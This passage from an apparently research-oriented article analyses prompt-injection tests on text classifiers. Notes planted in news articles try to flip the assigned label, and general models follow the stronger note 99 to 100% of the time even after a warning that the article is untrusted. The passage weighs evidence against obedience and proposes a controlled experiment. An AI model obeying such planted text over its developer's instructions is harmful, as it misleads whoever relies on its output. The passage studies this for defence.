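| Qwen3.8-Flash | General | 30% | 100% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 10% | 16% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Decision model | 1% | 75% |

In another condition, the researchers added a short warning to the question, saying that the article was untrusted and that the model should never follow instructions in it. With the warning, the stronger note changed none of Microsoft-Decision-1's 384 eligible answers, compared with 288 without it. On the general models, the note still succeeded 99 to 100% of the time despite the warning.

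These rates don't establish that decision training makes models less likely to follow instructions, or that Microsoft's model still follows its developer's instructions, though both may be true.

### Evidence or command

A planted note can change a classifier's answer without the model obeying anything. A classifier is supposed to use whatever in the text bears on the label, and a statement about the label does. If articles that describe themselves as world news usually are, a good classifier should take such a statement into account. By Bayes' rule,

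odds of world news after the note = odds before × p(note | world news) / p(note | sport).

Suppose a model gives a football report a 2% chance of being world news and a 98% chance of being sport. If the note is 100 times as likely to appear in a world-news article as in a sports article, the odds of world news rise from 1:49 to about 2:1, and the model's answer changes to world news. The model has made a reasonable inference from a false statement, but someone relying on the label gets the same wrong answer as if the model had obeyed a command.

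If a model treats the note as evidence, the note's effect should depend on how believable its statement is and how sure the model was without the note. A command with no information about the article should then have little effect. If the model obeys commands, such a command should work even when it provides no evidence for the answer.

Jev's response to the override command fits the first explanation better. The command adds no reason to think that the planter's tool would help the user, and it may make the surrounding text look less credible. But TypeSafe could also have trained Jev to recognise such commands and not obey them. Because Jev's training is secret, the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The plain request's larger effect may not be due to obedience either, since the request may have raised the tool's probability just by making its subject more prominent.

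With Microsoft's model, by contrast, the plain note changed only 2 of 384 answers, while a more forceful note that added a demand to the same statement changed 288. The statement alone had almost no effect, so the model seems to have been obeying the demand, although it may have treated the more authoritative-sounding note as stronger evidence. Both notes stated a topic, so these rates don't show what a demand would do by itself.

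The effect of the warning is the best sign that Microsoft's model follows instructions in the question. The warning changed accuracy on articles without notes by at most one point, so it didn't simply disrupt the model. But it both told the model not to follow instructions in the article and called the article untrusted. A model that only weighs evidence could discount the note because the article was called untrusted. Microsoft may also have trained its model on warnings of this kind.

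This test measures which of two conflicting texts a model follows, not how well it follows instructions in general. The general models can carry out far more varied instructions than a model limited to choosing options, yet the warning barely protected them from the stronger note. A model can fail the test because it follows the developer's instructions poorly or because it follows instructions from anyone too readily.

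The same warning had mixed effects on Jev. In one run, the stronger note's success rate fell from 15% to 9%, while the plain note's stayed at 10%. This would be expected if Jev treated the plain note as evidence and the stronger note's demand as a command, because the warning was to ignore commands, not to disbelieve statements. But the difference is fewer than 20 articles, and the warning also described the text as untrusted.

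### The experiment that is missing

The five systems differ in their underlying model, their prompt and how the researchers read their answers. GPT-6 Luna, Jev and Microsoft's model return probabilities through special interfaces. For the other two, the researchers calculated probabilities from the five most likely first tokens. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between general models and decision models, and the study treats its results as comparisons of whole systems.

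Microsoft-Decision-1 comes from Qwen3.5-9B, which the study didn't include. In Zhang and colleagues' test, which used other tasks, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B carried out most of the planted commands. The low rate for the plain note on Microsoft's model could therefore come from decision training, the task or how the note was written. An easy first step would be to run Qwen3.5-9B on the same articles, with the same prompt and lettered options.

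The Jeff models offer better pairs, because the weights of both versions are public. Each starts with the same letter scores as its original, so researchers could read both the same way. Rafe and Das (2026) already used this kind of control in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. They sent the same requests to eight decision models from six families and, for each one built from a text-writing model, also scored the untuned language model behind it. Their research questions cover accuracy, calibration, the number and naming of options, and when to pass a case to a stronger model, but not planted text.

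Even these pairs would show only what decision training does to a model that has already had instruction tuning. To find out whether a classifier inherits instruction following from pretraining, researchers would need to start from one base model and make four versions:

- the base model itself, with lettered options and no further training
- an assistant, made by instruction-tuning the base model
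- a classifier trained directly from the base model
- a classifier trained from the assistant, on the same decisions.

All four models should receive identical prompts, and their answers should be read from the scores they give the same letters. Ideally, the base model should come from before mid-training. Otherwise, the result will be weak evidence about what models learn from ordinary text.

Each article would then appear in four forms. The first would be unchanged. The second would include a harmless sentence that uses the words of the target label, and the third would state the label as a fact. The fourth would include a command that identifies an option only by its position in the list, so the command contains nothing about the article's topic. If the command changes more answers than the harmless sentence does, the model is acting on the command and not just responding to relevant words.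 Researchers should record changes in the probabilities as well as in the chosen label.

If the classifier trained from the base model followed more commands than the base model, decision training would have brought out instruction following, much as training on poems and Python did in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments. If it followed fewer, that would support using Jatmo's approach for classifiers. The classifier trained from the assistant would show how much of the assistant's instruction following remains after the same training.

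A fifth version could train on the same texts but always with the same question. This would test whether a classifier keeps the ability to follow instructions because its task requires it. If so, the version with a fixed question should obey fewer planted commands than the one that has to read a new question each time. The models should also be tested on the swapped definitions and negated questions, because a classifier that ignores planted commands is of little use if it also ignores its developer's instructions.
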